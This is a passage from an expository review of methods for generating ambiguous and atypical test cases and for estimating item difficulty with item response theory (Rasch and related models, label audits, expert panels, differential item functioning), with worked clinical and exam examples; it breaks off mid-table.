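Keeping only the human reviews with the highest mean probability lowered accuracy by less than two points, but the same rule roughly halved accuracy for synthetic texts from Llama and Gemma. According to the paper, this suggests that easy human texts are still informative and easy synthetic ones much less so. Selecting by correctness gave steadier results, and on the emotion task it raised the score for Qwen's data from 40.8 to 49.0. The hardest synthetic texts generally produced weak classifiers, perhaps because many were mislabeled.

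Some of the low scores look like the result of failed training runs. The Llama classifier with 17.6% accuracy scored exactly 20.0% on a second set of reviews, which is the score for giving every review the same label when five labels are equally common. The Olmo classifier trained on a random third has the same two scores, though training on a random third should not make a classifier useless. The table is therefore good evidence that the synthetic reviews were worse training data than the human ones, but weak evidence for any particular selection rule.

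None of the generators had more than 27 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may respond better to a request for ambiguity. The team also chose tasks on which human annotators agree fairly well, so the data contain few contested cases. The main limitation is that a classifier determines what counts as ambiguous. Synthetic texts that were easy for one classifier tended to be harder for another, and this tendency was stronger than in human texts. No expert judged whether any of the synthetic texts had more than one defensible label.

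### Exam questions at a requested difficulty

Examiners define a question's difficulty by how people answer it, so a model's difficulty ratings can be checked against human results. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rate multiple-choice questions from a college admission test of reading and writing. The set contained 1,443 questions, each already classed as easy, medium or hard. They scored the models' answers on 217 of these with weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises confusing easy with hard more than confusing neighbouring levels.

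The best language model, GPT-4.1, reached a kappa of 0.578 and put 62% of the questions in the right class. ConvBERT, a much smaller model that the team had trained on questions with known levels, reached a kappa of 0.625. Newer models did worse. GPT-5.4 classed three of the 65 hard questions as hard, 25 as medium and 37 as easy, and GPT-5 classed none of them as hard.

Wang and colleagues suggest a "curse of knowledge", in which a capable model underestimates how hard a question is for students because it can answer the question easily. The judges in the UK examination study, who could see the answers, made a similar mistake. Two results fit this explanation. GPT-5 judged difficulty better at its lowest reasoning setting (0.410) than at its default (0.198). Telling GPT-4.1 to respond as a weak student raised its score for identifying hard questions from 0.189 to 0.575 (1 is perfect). However,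 it then did worse on easy questions, and such role-playing helped little overall.

They infer, without having generated any questions, that models which cannot recognise a hard question may be unable to write one on request. This does not apply to every method, since a program can build difficulty into a question, for example by requiring more steps to reach the answer.

*KNIGHT* (2026) takes this approach with a knowledge graph, a network of facts joined by relations, and sets a question's difficulty by how deep in the graph it reaches. Thirty people answered the questions. Their error rates correlated at about 0.78 with a language model's uncertainty on the same material, although this figure compares whole datasets and difficulty levels, not single questions. *KAQG* (2025), which also uses a knowledge graph, reports 82% accuracy on questions meant to be easy and 63% on those meant to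 be hard. The hard questions were not markedly better at separating stronger examinees from weaker ones, and the accuracy gap between levels was much smaller on one of the three reading passages.

A third approach trains the generator on measured difficulty. *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes an earlier system in which question-answering programs of varying ability answered each question, a statistical model estimated the question's difficulty from their right and wrong answers, and the generator learned to write questions of a given difficulty. These estimates measure how hard a question is for the programs, which may differ from how hard it is for students.

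When nobody controlled the difficulty of AI-written medical exam questions, they were more often too easy and more often too hard than questions written by experts. In *Human Expertise Outperforms Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education Assessments*, four of 25 AI-written questions were moderately difficult, meaning that between 30% and 70% of students answered correctly, compared with 13 of 25 expert-written questions. The paper's significance test seems to treat percentages as counts. Using the actual counts gives a chi-squared value of about 9.4 instead of 37.6, so the difference is still significant, but the evidence for it is much weaker (p ≈ 0.02 instead of 0.0001).

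*Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* found that 12 of 25 AI questions were easy, compared with 7 of 25 human ones, but the difference in average difficulty was not significant. A meta-analysis, *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions*, pooled three comparisons of ChatGPT 3.5 with human authors and also found no significant difference, but its margin of error was very wide and the model is old.

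Even full control over difficulty would not produce ambiguous cases. A five-step question can be hard for students even though every expert gives the same answer. An ambiguous case needs evidence for more than one answer, and someone has to write that evidence into it.

### Editing a real case

One way to produce an ambiguous case is to start from a real case with a clear answer and change one fact at a time until the answer is in doubt. Most of the case remains as a clinician or lawyer recorded it, including the irrelevant details that generated cases tend to lack or to make too neat. The developer also knows which fact creates the doubt. Continuing until the answer changes outright would yield a matched decoy pair, which tests whether a model notices a decisive detail.

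Edits can make a case inconsistent. If a developer worsens a patient's kidney function but leaves the drug doses alone, an attentive doctor may base their answer on the apparent prescribing error. The developer also has to guess where the threshold lies, and may stop editing while experts still find the case easy.

### Fixing the considerations before writing

A developer can instead decide what will make the case difficult before the generator writes it. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *AIReg-Bench*, which tests whether language models can judge if an AI system complies with the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Companies rarely publish the technical documentation needed for such a judgment, so the team generated it.

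GPT-4.1-mini first wrote overviews of fictional high-risk systems for eight uses, such as credit scoring and exam proctoring. For each system and one of five articles of the Act, it then wrote a "compliance profile" stating whether and how the system should breach the article. Finally, it wrote the documentation, following the profile. This produced 120 excerpts, a third steered towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

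Writing the profile first separates deciding what a case contains from writing it, so a developer can check the plan and vary it deliberately. These profiles specify a violation, whereas a profile for an ambiguous case would list the facts on each side and forbid any other fact that would settle the matter. Without that rule, a generator that tends towards typical cases may add a familiar detail that makes the answer obvious.

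### Revision with experts

When Marino and colleagues used simple prompts, the violations in the resulting excerpts were "exceedingly obvious, superficial, and unrealistic". The team then revised the prompts over several rounds with some of the legal experts who would later annotate the data, including an EU-qualified lawyer. They report that the revisions significantly improved the excerpts, and the experts' median plausibility rating for the final set was 4 out of 5.

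The paper's main text gives no ratings for the early excerpts, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Some raters of the final excerpts had also helped revise the prompts, which could have made them generous. Plausibility also differs from subtlety, since a realistic document can still contain an obvious breach. Still, the experts could explain what was wrong with an excerpt, for instance that no company would admit such a failing in its own documentation. Data maps and difficulty scores don't provide such explanations.

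### Why the generator cannot supply the label

A generated case comes with the label that the prompt or profile specified. That label is usually right for a typical case, but for an ambiguous one it records only what the developer asked for. The correct target there is the distribution of expert answers, which is unknown until experts have answered.

In *AIReg-Bench*, legal experts' ratings sometimes differed from the intended labels. Three of six experts rated each excerpt from 1 (compliance very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), and 154 of the 360 ratings were a 4 or a 5. The 40 excerpts meant to be compliant account for at most 120 of those, so at least 34 of the high ratings went to excerpts that the generator was instructed to make non-compliant. Either the generator failed to write the breach or the experts did not regard what it wrote as one, and in both cases the intended label would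 have been misleading.

Experts also disagreed with each other. Agreement across the dataset was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. On one credit-scoring excerpt, the three ratings were 1, 5 and 5. The paper scores language models against the median, which here is 5, so a model that answered 5 would count as exactly right even though one of the three experts thought compliance very unlikely. The experts could mark an excerpt as difficult, but few did, so comparing their answers is a much better way to find hard cases than asking them to flag them.

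Part of the disagreement came from differences in how strict the raters were. One of the six tended to rate well below the others and another well above, and alpha rises to 0.786 without those two. A panel's split on a case can reflect the choice of raters as well as the content of the case.

Small panels also miss disagreement. If 60% of all experts would answer yes on a case, three experts drawn at random will be unanimous 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). Ten experts will be unanimous less than 1% of the time. But even if ten experts split six to four, the share of all experts who would answer yes could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

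Asking the generator for the distribution of expert answers does not avoid the problem. A language model can write that 60% of cardiologists would prescribe a drug, but that is a forecast, and someone would have to ask cardiologists to check it.

### One case from seed to panel

The case of the frail man of 88 who often falls illustrates the whole process, using invented details and votes. The seed is an anonymised record of a man of 72 with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause a stroke. He also has high blood pressure and has already had a small stroke. He has never had a serious bleed and lives independently. The question is whether to prescribe a blood thinner, which would lower his risk of stroke but raise his risk of bleeding.

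Before editing the record, the developer lists the considerations for and against the drug. The patient's heartbeat, age and earlier stroke favour it. Frailty and repeated falls count against it, because the drug makes bleeding from a fall more dangerous. The profile excludes a recent brain haemorrhage, since that would settle the question for most cardiologists. It also excludes a refusal by the patient, which would raise a different question.

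The generator then rewrites the record for a man of 88 who falls about once a month. Its first draft adds that he was in hospital three weeks ago with bleeding around the brain after a fall. This detail is realistic and very typical of such stories, but it conflicts with the profile, so a cardiologist helping with revision removes it. She also adds a kidney function result that is normal for his age, because the draft gave none and she could not choose a dose without it. The generator labels the case "prescribe".

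Ten other cardiologists now answer independently, without seeing the label or the profile. Each decides whether to prescribe and gives a one-sentence reason. Each of the other versions goes to a different panel of ten, because anyone who saw two versions would notice which fact had changed.

| Version | Prescribe | Do not prescribe |
|---|---|---|
| Seed: aged 72, no falls | 10 | 0 |
| Aged 88, frail, one fall in the past year | 9 | 1 |
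| Aged 88, frail, falls about once a month | 6 | 4 |
| The same, with the recent brain haemorrhage | 1 | 9 |

Only the third version is clearly contested. The developer stores it with the 0.6/0.4 distribution and the panel size, and drops the generator's label. Nine of ten cardiologists treated the second version as routine, although it looked like a hard case.

The developer still needs to read the panelists' reasons. If the four who declined wrote that the danger of bleeding outweighs the benefit in a man this frail, they weighed the same facts differently from the other six, and the case can go into the dataset. If three of them wrote that they would first want to know why he falls, the case lacks information that a clinic could obtain. The developer would then either add the cause of the falls and send the new version to a fresh panel, or keep the case as ambiguous and add "investigate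 the falls first" as a possible answer.

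## Estimating item difficulty with item response theory

The simplest measure of an item's difficulty is its failure rate, the share of test-takers who get it wrong. That rate depends on who took the test. Suppose three weak models answer one question and three strong models answer another, and one model in each group fails. Both questions have a failure rate of one in three, but the second is harder. Data maps have a similar limitation, because they measure difficulty for a single classifier. Item response theory, which examiners have used for decades, avoids this by estimating test-takers' ability and item difficulty together.

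### The Rasch model

The simplest version is named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives the probability that test-taker j answers item i correctly:

P(Y_ij = 1) = σ(θ_j − b_i), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Y_ij is 1 if test-taker j answers item i correctly and 0 if not. θ_j is the test-taker's ability, and b_i is the item's difficulty on the same scale. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is one half.

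A model of ability 1 therefore succeeds with probability σ(2) = 0.88 on an item of difficulty −1, σ(1) = 0.73 on an item of difficulty 0, and σ(−1) = 0.27 on an item of difficulty 2. For a model of ability −1, the three probabilities are 0.50, 0.27 and 0.05. The item of difficulty 0 has a failure rate of 27% among models of ability 1 and 73% among models of ability −1, but its difficulty is the same for both groups.

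### From answers to difficulties

Researchers start with a response matrix, which has a row for each item, a column for each model and the result in each cell. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave most models several attempts at each item and recorded the share that succeeded. Software then looks for the model abilities and item difficulties that make the observed results most probable.

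If the models' abilities are known, the best estimate of a Rasch item's difficulty is the value that makes the expected number of right answers equal the observed number. Suppose the three weak models have abilities −1, 0 and 1, and two of them succeed. The difficulty is about −0.8, because the success probabilities at that value are 0.45, 0.69 and 0.86, which add up to 2. If the strong models have abilities 1, 2 and 3, and two of them succeed on their question, the same calculation gives 1.2. The two questions therefore differ in difficulty by two units despite having the same failure rate.

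The abilities are unknown too, so the software estimates them along with the difficulties. To compare the weak and strong models, it needs other items that both groups answered. It also needs a fixed zero point, usually the average ability, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged. An item that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, has no finite difficulty estimate, so researchers either remove it or add a prior assumption that extreme difficulties are unlikely.

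If every model has answered every item, Rasch difficulties rank the items in the same order as failure rates. The benefit of fitting a Rasch model is then a scale that lets researchers add new models and items without testing everything again.

Standard software can fail on large matrices of answers. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) fitted a more flexible model to the answers of 2,211 language models on six benchmarks with 541 to 12,032 items each. A widely used package failed to converge on four of the six benchmarks. Their method converged on all six and ran 41 to 86 times as fast as the fastest alternative.

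### Discrimination and guessing

The Rasch estimate depends only on how many models succeed. In the example above, the difficulty would still be −0.8 if the two weakest models had succeeded and the strongest had failed. The two-parameter model uses this information by giving each item a discrimination a_i:

P(Y_ij = 1) = σ(a_i(θ_j − b_i))

Discrimination measures how sharply success rises with ability. For example, if two items have difficulty 0 but discriminations of 1.5 and 0.3, the probability of success between abilities −1 and 1 rises from 0.18 to 0.82 on the first item and from 0.43 to 0.57 on the second. For a test-taker of ability 0, the information each item gives about ability is proportional to the square of its discrimination, so 25 items of the second kind would give as much information as one of the first.

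The three-parameter model adds a guessing level c_i, the probability that even a very weak test-taker succeeds:

P(Y_ij = 1) = c_i + (1 − c_i)σ(a_i(θ_j − b_i))

With four answer options, c_i is typically around 0.25. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty then succeeds with probability 0.625 instead of 0.5.

### Difficult items and faulty ones

A difficult item separates strong test-takers from weak ones, because only the strong ones get it right. If an item is ambiguous, stronger test-takers may be no more likely to match the labelled answer. If the label is wrong, they are less likely to match it, which gives the item negative discrimination. The table gives the probability of matching the label for four invented items.

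| Item | Ability −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty (a = 1.5, b = 0) | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Difficult (a = 1.5, b = 2) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Ambiguous (a = 0.3, b = 0) | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Mislabelled (a = −0.8, b = 0) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

In a panel with one model at each of these abilities, the expected failure rate is 69% for the difficult item and 65% for the mislabelled one. A developer who selected hard cases by failure rate would keep both. The Rasch model also treats a mislabelled item as a difficult one, because it assumes that all items discriminate equally.

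Low discrimination can also mean that an item is too hard for the whole panel. If no model in the table had an ability above 0, the difficult item would show almost no variation. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, may have found an example in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They estimated zero discrimination for 121 of the 270 high-school mathematics questions, compared with 5 of the 193 on government and politics. The mathematics questions with positive discrimination had a median difficulty of 2.3, far above the average model's ability, so many models were probably guessing.

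Some fitting methods, including the one by Qu and colleagues, do not allow negative discrimination. This makes the results easier to interpret, but a mislabelled item then gets a discrimination of zero and looks like an uninformative item.

An item can have high discrimination even when experts disagree about the answer. Suppose cardiologists split six to four on whether to prescribe a blood thinner, the label records the majority answer, and stronger models give that answer more often. The item would then discriminate well, even though four in ten of the cardiologists reject its label.

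### An audit of benchmark labels

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used these patterns to look for wrong labels in seven benchmarks with 20,986 items. Four require picking the best of several AI responses, and the other three contain multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. Land and Bikel used the answers of 114 models from 2023 to 2026, leaving out models whose patterns of right and wrong answers were nearly the same as another model's.

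It used a four-parameter model, which adds a ceiling d_i, the probability that an extremely strong model matches the label:

P(Y_ij = 1) = c_i + (d_i − c_i)σ(a_i(θ_j − b_i))

The ceiling should be close to 1 for a sound item and close to 0 for a mislabelled one, because the strongest models would almost never choose the wrong answer that is labelled correct. However, the software sometimes estimated the ceiling poorly, giving one mislabelled item a value of 0.73.

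Land and Bikel therefore fitted two curves to the answers for each item, one with the ceiling fixed at 1, so that success rises with ability, and one with the ceiling fixed at 0, so that success falls with ability. They flagged the items that the falling curve fitted better and ranked them by how much better it fitted.

The procedure flagged 874 items. To check them, GPT-5.4 read arguments from strong models for and against each label, then judged whether the label was correct, wrong or open to legitimate disagreement. It judged the label wrong or open to disagreement for 81% of the flagged items, compared with 3% of the rest. Excluding items open to legitimate disagreement, 95% of the 200 highest-ranked items had wrong labels. Ranking by low discrimination in a plain two-parameter model gave 72.5%, and counting how many of the ten strongest models rejected the label gave 91.5%.

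Many of the errors came from mechanical labelling rules. In one item, the answer labelled as better was that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan. Other errors were copied from older datasets. Some items had no single best answer, and these tended to rank lower, as one would expect if ambiguity weakens the link between ability and success without reversing it.

GPT-5.4's judgments are weak evidence because it may share mistakes with the strong models whose answers led to the flags. Removing it from the panel left the ranking almost unchanged, but this does not rule out errors that many models share. The closest thing to an expert check came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that were each accepted only after two independent experts answered them correctly. Land and Bikel assumed that its labels were right, but the procedure still flagged six of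 its 165 questions. The weaker models seemed to guess on these six, while the stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong answer.

An atypical medical case could produce the same pattern. A weak model might guess correctly, while a stronger one matches the case to a familiar disease and misses the detail that rules it out. Success would then fall as ability rises, even though the label is right. A developer who deleted every flagged item would therefore delete the best tests of prototype matching. Land and Bikel recommend using the ranking to choose items for human review, not to change labels automatically.

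The audit also found one reward model that agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. The labels may have been in its training data, or it may have been tuned too closely to the benchmarks. A model can therefore score well on questionable items by reproducing their labels.

### The spread of difficulty in 25 benchmarks

Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science, medicine and other fields. They ran the same 12 models, with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters, on 21 of them. For the other four, which test longer tasks such as repairing software, they used published results from 15 to 66 models. They used the Rasch model, with a guessing level for multiple-choice questions, and rescaled each benchmark's difficulties from 0 for the easiest item to 1 for the hardest.

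They then calculated how far the items would have to move, on average, to be evenly spread along the scale. This distance was at least 0.10 in ten benchmarks. It was 0.157 for MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions. An uneven spread can distort a comparison between two models in the same way as a test with 950 typical and 50 atypical cases. If the gap between the models changes at a steady rate along the scale, by at most L in total, the distortion is at most L times the average distance. With L = 0.3, the models' overall gap on MedQA could differ by up to 4.7 percentage points from their gap on an evenly spread test.

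Eight benchmarks had no items across a gap of at least 0.10 on the difficulty scale. On a 40-question mathematics test, the largest gap covered 22% of the scale. Sun and colleagues prove that a test can miss an improvement confined to such a gap, however many times the models take it. The position of the gaps depends partly on the most extreme items, though, because a single item at the top of the scale pushes all the others closer together. If that item is mislabelled, the gap below it results from a data error.

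To fill the gaps, the team had a model rewrite existing questions, measured the new versions' difficulty with the original panel, and started the next round from those closest to the target difficulty. After at most eight rounds, the chosen questions were on average 0.005 from the target, compared with 0.048 for a simpler method with the same budget. Measuring difficulty after each rewrite seems to work much better than asking a generator for a hard question and assuming the result is hard. But the team used the same difficulty estimates to choose and evaluate the questions, so the errors would probably be larger with a new panel.

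Sun and colleagues defend the Rasch model with a statistical comparison that penalises extra parameters. Rasch did better than the two-parameter model on 21 benchmarks, and the two-parameter fits for the other four were unreliable. However, this may be because 12 models are too few to estimate each item's discrimination, even if the true discriminations differ.

When pairs of models were compared on each MedQA item, the model with the lower overall score did better in 26% of comparisons, the highest rate of any benchmark tested. The rate on AIME24, a mathematics competition, was 4%. Part of the difference is noise, since models can guess on MedQA and each had four attempts per question instead of 32. Some of it may come from ambiguous or mislabelled questions, but the Rasch model cannot identify them.

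### Language models as graders

*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) applies the Rasch model to grading, a task that calls for judgment. Seventeen open models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, graded students' short answers to science questions in two datasets. For each answer, the models chose one of five labels, such as "correct", "contradictory" or "partially correct but incomplete". Each student's answer was an item, and a model succeeded on it if it chose the experts' label.

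Many students answered the same question, and a model might find one question unusually easy or hard to grade. The team allowed for this by adding a term to the formula:

P(Y_ij = 1) = σ(θ_j − b_i + u_jq)

Here u_jq is the amount by which model j does better or worse than expected on answers to question q.

The team divided the answers into five equal groups by estimated difficulty. On the hardest fifth of one dataset, accuracy ranged from 2.1% to 16.6% among the five models the team compared in detail. Accuracy inevitably falls somewhat as estimated difficulty rises, because the estimates come from the same models' errors, but it fell at different rates for different models. These rates correlated at 0.84 between the two datasets across the 17 models, so they seem to be a fairly stable property of each model.

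On hard answers, the models increasingly chose "partially correct but incomplete", whatever the right label was. This resembles the way models put ambiguous Bengali posts in a default class. Answers that really were partially correct were often graded as correct.

Harder answers also tended to be less similar in meaning to the reference answer and to other students' answers. This links difficulty to atypicality, but the correlations were modest. For example, difficulty correlated at −0.30 in one dataset with how strongly the reference answer implied the student's answer. Cong and colleagues did not estimate discrimination, so the hardest group may include mislabelled answers and answers on which graders would disagree.

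### Predicting the difficulty of Brazilian exam items

Fitting any of these models requires many answers to each item, which for a human exam means testing people. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, examined whether a language model could predict an item's difficulty from its text. They used 1,031 questions from the ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam, for which the exam authority publishes three-parameter estimates based on students' answers. Ten language models rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 10, using eight kinds of prompt.

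The best models ranked the questions in roughly the right order of difficulty (the paper calls the rank correlation moderate) but systematically underestimated how difficult the questions were. The models did much worse on the 38% of questions with images, which they received as text descriptions. When the prompt mentioned the students' background, the ratings changed little and inconsistently.

The underestimation fits the "curse of knowledge" that Wang and colleagues proposed for admission-test questions. However, its size depends on how Brant and colleagues converted the official difficulties to the 1–10 scale. They placed −3 at 1 and 3 at 10, which a model could not have known from the question. The rank correlations do not depend on this choice, so they are better evidence of how well the models judge difficulty.

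### Few independent respondents

Exam boards can test thousands of students, but researchers rarely have that many distinct models. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the standard error of an item's difficulty fell with the square root of the number of respondents, so halving it took four times as many models. Asking the same model again reduces the noise in its results but does not add a respondent.

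Small panels also make it harder to find faulty items. When Land and Bikel reduced their panel from 114 models to 29, the share of wrong labels among the 100 highest-ranked items fell from 98% to 90%. With seven models it was 71%.

Related models add less information than the same number of unrelated ones, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In the MMLU data, models derived from Mistral models had a distinct pattern of answers. Sun and colleagues found that removing any one of their 12 models hardly changed the difficulty estimates, which correlated with the originals at 0.91 or more. This is a lenient test because each new estimate uses 11 of the original 12 models. Cong and colleagues instead split their 17 graders into two groups, and the two sets of difficulties correlated at about 0.79.

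Takayama and Shimizu propose to get more information from each model by using the probability it gives to the right option. If the probability is 0.9 on one item and 0.55 on another, both usually count as right answers, but the difference says something about the items. Their method replaces the 1 or 0 with the probability q_ij and chooses the parameters that minimise:

−Σ [q_ij log μ_ij + (1 − q_ij) log(1 − μ_ij)]

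Here μ_ij is the success probability under the two-parameter model. The same formula also works for answers scored as right or wrong, so the analysis can include models whose probabilities are unavailable.

In a simulation that started with 100 models scored right or wrong, adding 50 models that gave probabilities reduced the errors in the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 scored right or wrong. But the simulation assumed that the probabilities were less noisy than single answers and had the same average. When it started instead with 100 models that gave probabilities, adding right-or-wrong results at first made the estimates worse.

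The assumption of equal averages failed on real data. Takayama and Shimizu found 22 models that had probabilities on one public leaderboard and right-or-wrong results on another. Most had a higher estimated ability on the right-or-wrong results. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.6 on every question and always chooses the most probable option has an accuracy of 100% but an average probability of 60%. Differences in the prompts may also have contributed. The method also cannot make related models independent.

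### One ability or several

All of these models represent a test-taker's ability as a single number. If recognising typical cases and judging atypical ones are partly separate skills, a test of mostly typical cases will mainly measure the first. The estimated ability will then be a poor predictor of success on atypical items, so these items will appear to have low discrimination. Removing them would make the test more consistent but less useful as a test of judgment.

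Land and Bikel's procedure has a similar step. When estimating the models' abilities, it leaves out 2,864 items on which success did not track the models' overall performance closely enough. This is reasonable for finding wrong labels, and the procedure examines those items afterwards, but by then the majority of items has determined which models count as strong.

Researchers can fit models with two or three abilities, but these need more data. Sun and colleagues tried such models on 15 of their smaller benchmarks, and most of the fits were unstable. Takayama and Shimizu fitted each MMLU subject separately, which avoids combining law and mathematics but would not separate typical from atypical questions within medicine. A developer who suspects that a test measures two skills can instead write enough items for each skill and estimate the two abilities separately.

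### Difficulty for models and for people

Item difficulties estimated from models' answers measure how hard the items are for those models, but they may resemble the difficulties estimated for people. Brant and colleagues cite work by Liu and others in which estimates from a varied group of models correlated highly with estimates from people, and Qu and colleagues report that their own estimates agreed with human annotations.

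Such correlations cover whole tests, so a few atypical items hardly affect them. Unusual wording, like that of some variants in the UK examination study, might affect models more than students, or less, while the overall correlation stayed high. Detecting this difference requires comparing models and students item by item.

### Differential item functioning

Psychometricians developed tests for differential item functioning to find exam questions that are unfair to a group of candidates. An item functions differently if members of one group are less likely to get it right than equally able members of another group. A difference in average scores is not enough to show this, since one group may know more. Takayama and Shimizu assume that items work the same way for all their models, which a test for differential item functioning can check.

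To detect reliance on typicality, a researcher could give physicians and language models a set of typical cases and sort the respondents into bands by score. Within each band, the researcher would then compare how the two groups did on an atypical case. The table gives invented results for one such case, with 40 physicians and 40 models in each band.

| Score on typical cases | Physicians right | Models right |
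|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Middle | 30 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| High | 36 of 40 | 24 of 40 |

The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the bands into one odds ratio. For each band, it multiplies the number of physicians who were right by the number of models that were wrong, and divides by the size of the band. It then divides the sum of these values by the corresponding sum for physicians who were wrong and models that were right. Here the ratio is 1,836/476, or about 3.9. If the Rasch model holds within each group, the natural logarithm of this ratio, about 1.35, is how much harder the item is for the models than for the physicians.

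One item cannot show that typicality is the cause. The models might do badly because the case mentions a rare drug or contains a confusing abbreviation. The researcher would need many items to check whether the difference grows as the cases lose more of their usual features. Pairs of cases that describe the same disease and differ only in those features would be better still.

The typical cases used for matching should include hard ones, such as the classic form of a rare disease. Otherwise most physicians and models will have nearly perfect scores, and the bands will not separate strong performers from weak ones. The atypical cases should not count towards the matching score, because if the models are weak on all of them, including them would lower the models' estimated ability and hide part of the difference. Testing 120 versions of a few base models also provides much less evidence than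 testing 120 independent models.

Physicians also rely on typicality to some extent, so the comparison shows only whether models rely on it more. Finding no difference would therefore not prove that the models exercise good judgment. The comparison also requires a correct answer for every item, because on a contested case a difference between the groups would mean only that models and physicians favour different answers.

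## Splitting a test by typicality and expert agreement

A difficulty estimate does not show why a case is hard. The case may lack the usual features of its disease, or experts may disagree about it. To find out, a developer can have one group of experts rate how typical each case is and a second group answer the cases, before any model takes the test. The developer then sorts the cases into four categories, according to whether each case is typical and whether the second group agreed on the answer.

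### Filling the four cells

The typicality raters need to know the diagnosis, because a case is typical or atypical only in relation to a diagnosis. Each rater scores how well the case fits the usual picture of its diagnosis, say from 1 to 7. If the diagnosis is in dispute, they rate the fit with each candidate. The raters should finish before anyone runs a model on the cases. A rater who knows that a model failed a case may rate it as atypical for that reason, and a finding that models fail on atypical cases would then be circular.

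The panel has to exclude the typicality raters, because they have seen the diagnosis. Panelists answer alone, without seeing the diagnosis or the typicality ratings. The developer sets the cut-offs for agreement in advance. With ten panelists, a case might count as agreed if at least nine give the same answer, and as contested if no answer gets more than seven votes. Cases where the most common answer gets eight votes fit neither group, so the developer can leave them out or analyse agreement on a continuous scale.

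One or two raters are probably too few to rate typicality reliably. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, asked ten physicians to rate 200 questions as easy, medium or hard, and to mark five models' answers to each as right or wrong. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.598 for whether an answer was right but only 0.208 for difficulty. If we treat 0.208 as the reliability r of a single rating, the standard formula for the reliability of an average of k ratings, kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), gives 0.34 for two ratings and 0.72 for ten. Raters may agree better on typicality than on difficulty, but a developer should check this on a sample.

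Most of the other 3,600 questions in that study had two or three raters. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 75.9% of the easiest group correctly and 47.3% of the hardest. However, the physicians saw the models' answers while they rated difficulty, so a question may have seemed harder because the models had got it wrong.

The panel is also hard to replace with software. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 cases in which physicians judged whether a model's reply to a health question met a written criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. The true share may be higher, because 94% of the cases had only two graders and small panels miss disagreement. Simple features of the text, such as its length, predicted disagreement only slightly better than chance (area under the curve 0.58), and a numerical representation of its meaning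 did no better than chance (0.485).

Some disagreement comes from gaps in the case. When a health question lacked context or was unclearly phrased, the physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. When the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, they disagreed on 13.4%. This difference supports reading the panelists' reasons before calling a case contested. The physicians were grading replies and could all approve of one that explained the uncertainty well, so they might still disagree about how to treat an ambiguous case.

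### Predictions for each cell

Expert judgment and prototype matching predict different results in three of the four cells. The last two examples in the table are invented.

| Cell | Example | Expert judgment | Prototype matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, agreed | A young woman with a classic migraine | Right and confident | Right and confident |
| Atypical, agreed | An inflamed gallbladder with pain in the middle of the abdomen | Usually right, and fairly confident | Often wrong; confident if the case looks like another disease, unsure if it looks like none |
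| Typical, contested | A textbook case of small thyroid cancer, where surgeons split over removing half the gland or all of it | Usually gives the majority answer, with confidence close to the experts' split | Gives the textbook answer with high confidence |
| Atypical, contested | A frail woman of 90 whose heart attack causes confusion but no chest pain, where cardiologists split over an invasive procedure | Usually gives the majority answer, with confidence close to the split | Matches fewer experts; confidence depends on resemblance |

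Accuracy is most informative on atypical cases with an agreed answer. On typical contested cases, a prototype matcher can achieve the highest possible accuracy if the textbook answer is also the majority's, so only its confidence can distinguish it from a model with expert judgment. A model that does badly on atypical cases and reports low confidence in them would still lack the experts' judgment, but its users would at least have a warning.

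Older models tended to be overconfident on unusual inputs. *Beyond Confidence* (Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues, 2023) grouped inputs by atypicality and by the model's confidence. Among predictions with similar confidence, those for atypical inputs were less accurate. Accuracy also fell with atypicality for a 7-billion-parameter language model that classified short texts. These results fit prototype matching, but any statistical model could produce them, because it has less to learn from where training examples are few. The experiments also did not measure expert disagreement.

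### Training on generated and on real cases

A low score on atypical cases may come from a weakness in the base model rather than from generated training data. To isolate the effect of the generated data, a developer would train two copies of one base model, one on generated cases and one on real cases, and give both the same tests. The two training sets should be the same size, have the same mix of diagnoses, and be labeled by the same experts. The tests should include both generated and real cases, because each copy will probably do best on cases like those it was trained on.

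The table gives invented results for cases with an agreed answer. It includes the untrained base model and a third copy trained on the same number of real cases, all of which experts rated as typical.

| Training data | Generated test cases | Real typical cases | Real atypical cases |
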